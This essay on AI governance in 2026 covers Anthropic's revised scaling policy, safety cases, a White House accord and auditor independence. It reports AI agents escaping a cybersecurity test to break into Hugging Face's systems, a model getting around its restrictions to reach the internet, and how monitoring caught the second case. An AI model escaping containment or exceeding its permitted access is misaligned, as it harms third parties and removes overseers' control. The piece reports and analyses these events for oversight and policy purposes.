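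Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) may produce better information than the old one, because a Risk Report can describe dangers that a single threshold misses. But a report that finds a serious danger does not itself stop anything. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and can rewrite it quickly. It had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. In September, another model got around its restrictions and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating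 three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

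A safety case would have required someone to write down why the model in the July test needed no monitoring. A colleague might have questioned that assumption, but the same underestimate could have gone into the document unchallenged. Much depends on who reviews the document. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases, and an operator may not run a platform until the regulator accepts its case. Under OpenAI's statement, the company judges its own argument, and full safety cases are an aspiration. Training resumed on 1 October, three days after the statement. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

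President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

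The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the company should release a particular model. None of the four layers makes the auditor's approval a condition of release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing.

An auditor who depends on the company being audited for work may be reluctant to find fault. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much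 more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Without waiting for a law, AI companies could copy this arrangement by paying into a shared fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

### When rivals do not stop

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge was competition. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". If a cautious developer stops and a reckless one takes its place, the world may be no safer, and the cautious developer loses its influence over the technology.

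The argument depends on how much of the harm would happen anyway. Let *H* be the expected harm from going ahead, *s* the share of it that rivals would cause if this developer stopped, and *C* the cost of stopping, including lost influence. Stopping is then worthwhile if:

(1 − s)H > C

Suppose the total harm, *H*, is 100 and a developer's loss from stopping, *C*, is 20. If rivals would cause 90 per cent of the harm anyway (*s* = 0.9), stopping prevents only 10, which is less than the developer would lose. Every developer can make the same calculation, so all of them go ahead. If one rule binds them all, no rival can step in, *s* falls to zero, and stopping prevents the full 100.

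However, *s* varies with the kind of harm. It may well be high when criminals could use any of several similar models, but it is close to zero when the danger comes from a developer's own training or testing. No rival would have broken into Hugging Face in July if OpenAI had stopped its agents from doing so. Competition is therefore a poor reason to weaken a precondition on training runs, even where it is a fair reason to reconsider one on release. A long halt to training would still make a developer fall behind its rivals, which raises *C*, but OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests that a short halt is manageable.

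Critics also reply that dropping a pledge changes what rivals do. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. If a developer will abandon its promise once rivals press ahead, those rivals gain nothing by holding back, and *s* rises for everyone. This effect is hard to measure, and rivals might not follow a developer that kept its promise.

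A safety commitment can make an exception for competition and still limit what a company does. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are much better than an unstated exception, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

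Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI has argued that international standards would help to solve collective-action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Medicines show how common rules can work within one country, because a manufacturer that waits for FDA approval does not lose American customers to one that refuses to wait. The accord leaves open whether its measures will become law, but until they do it binds nobody. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing.
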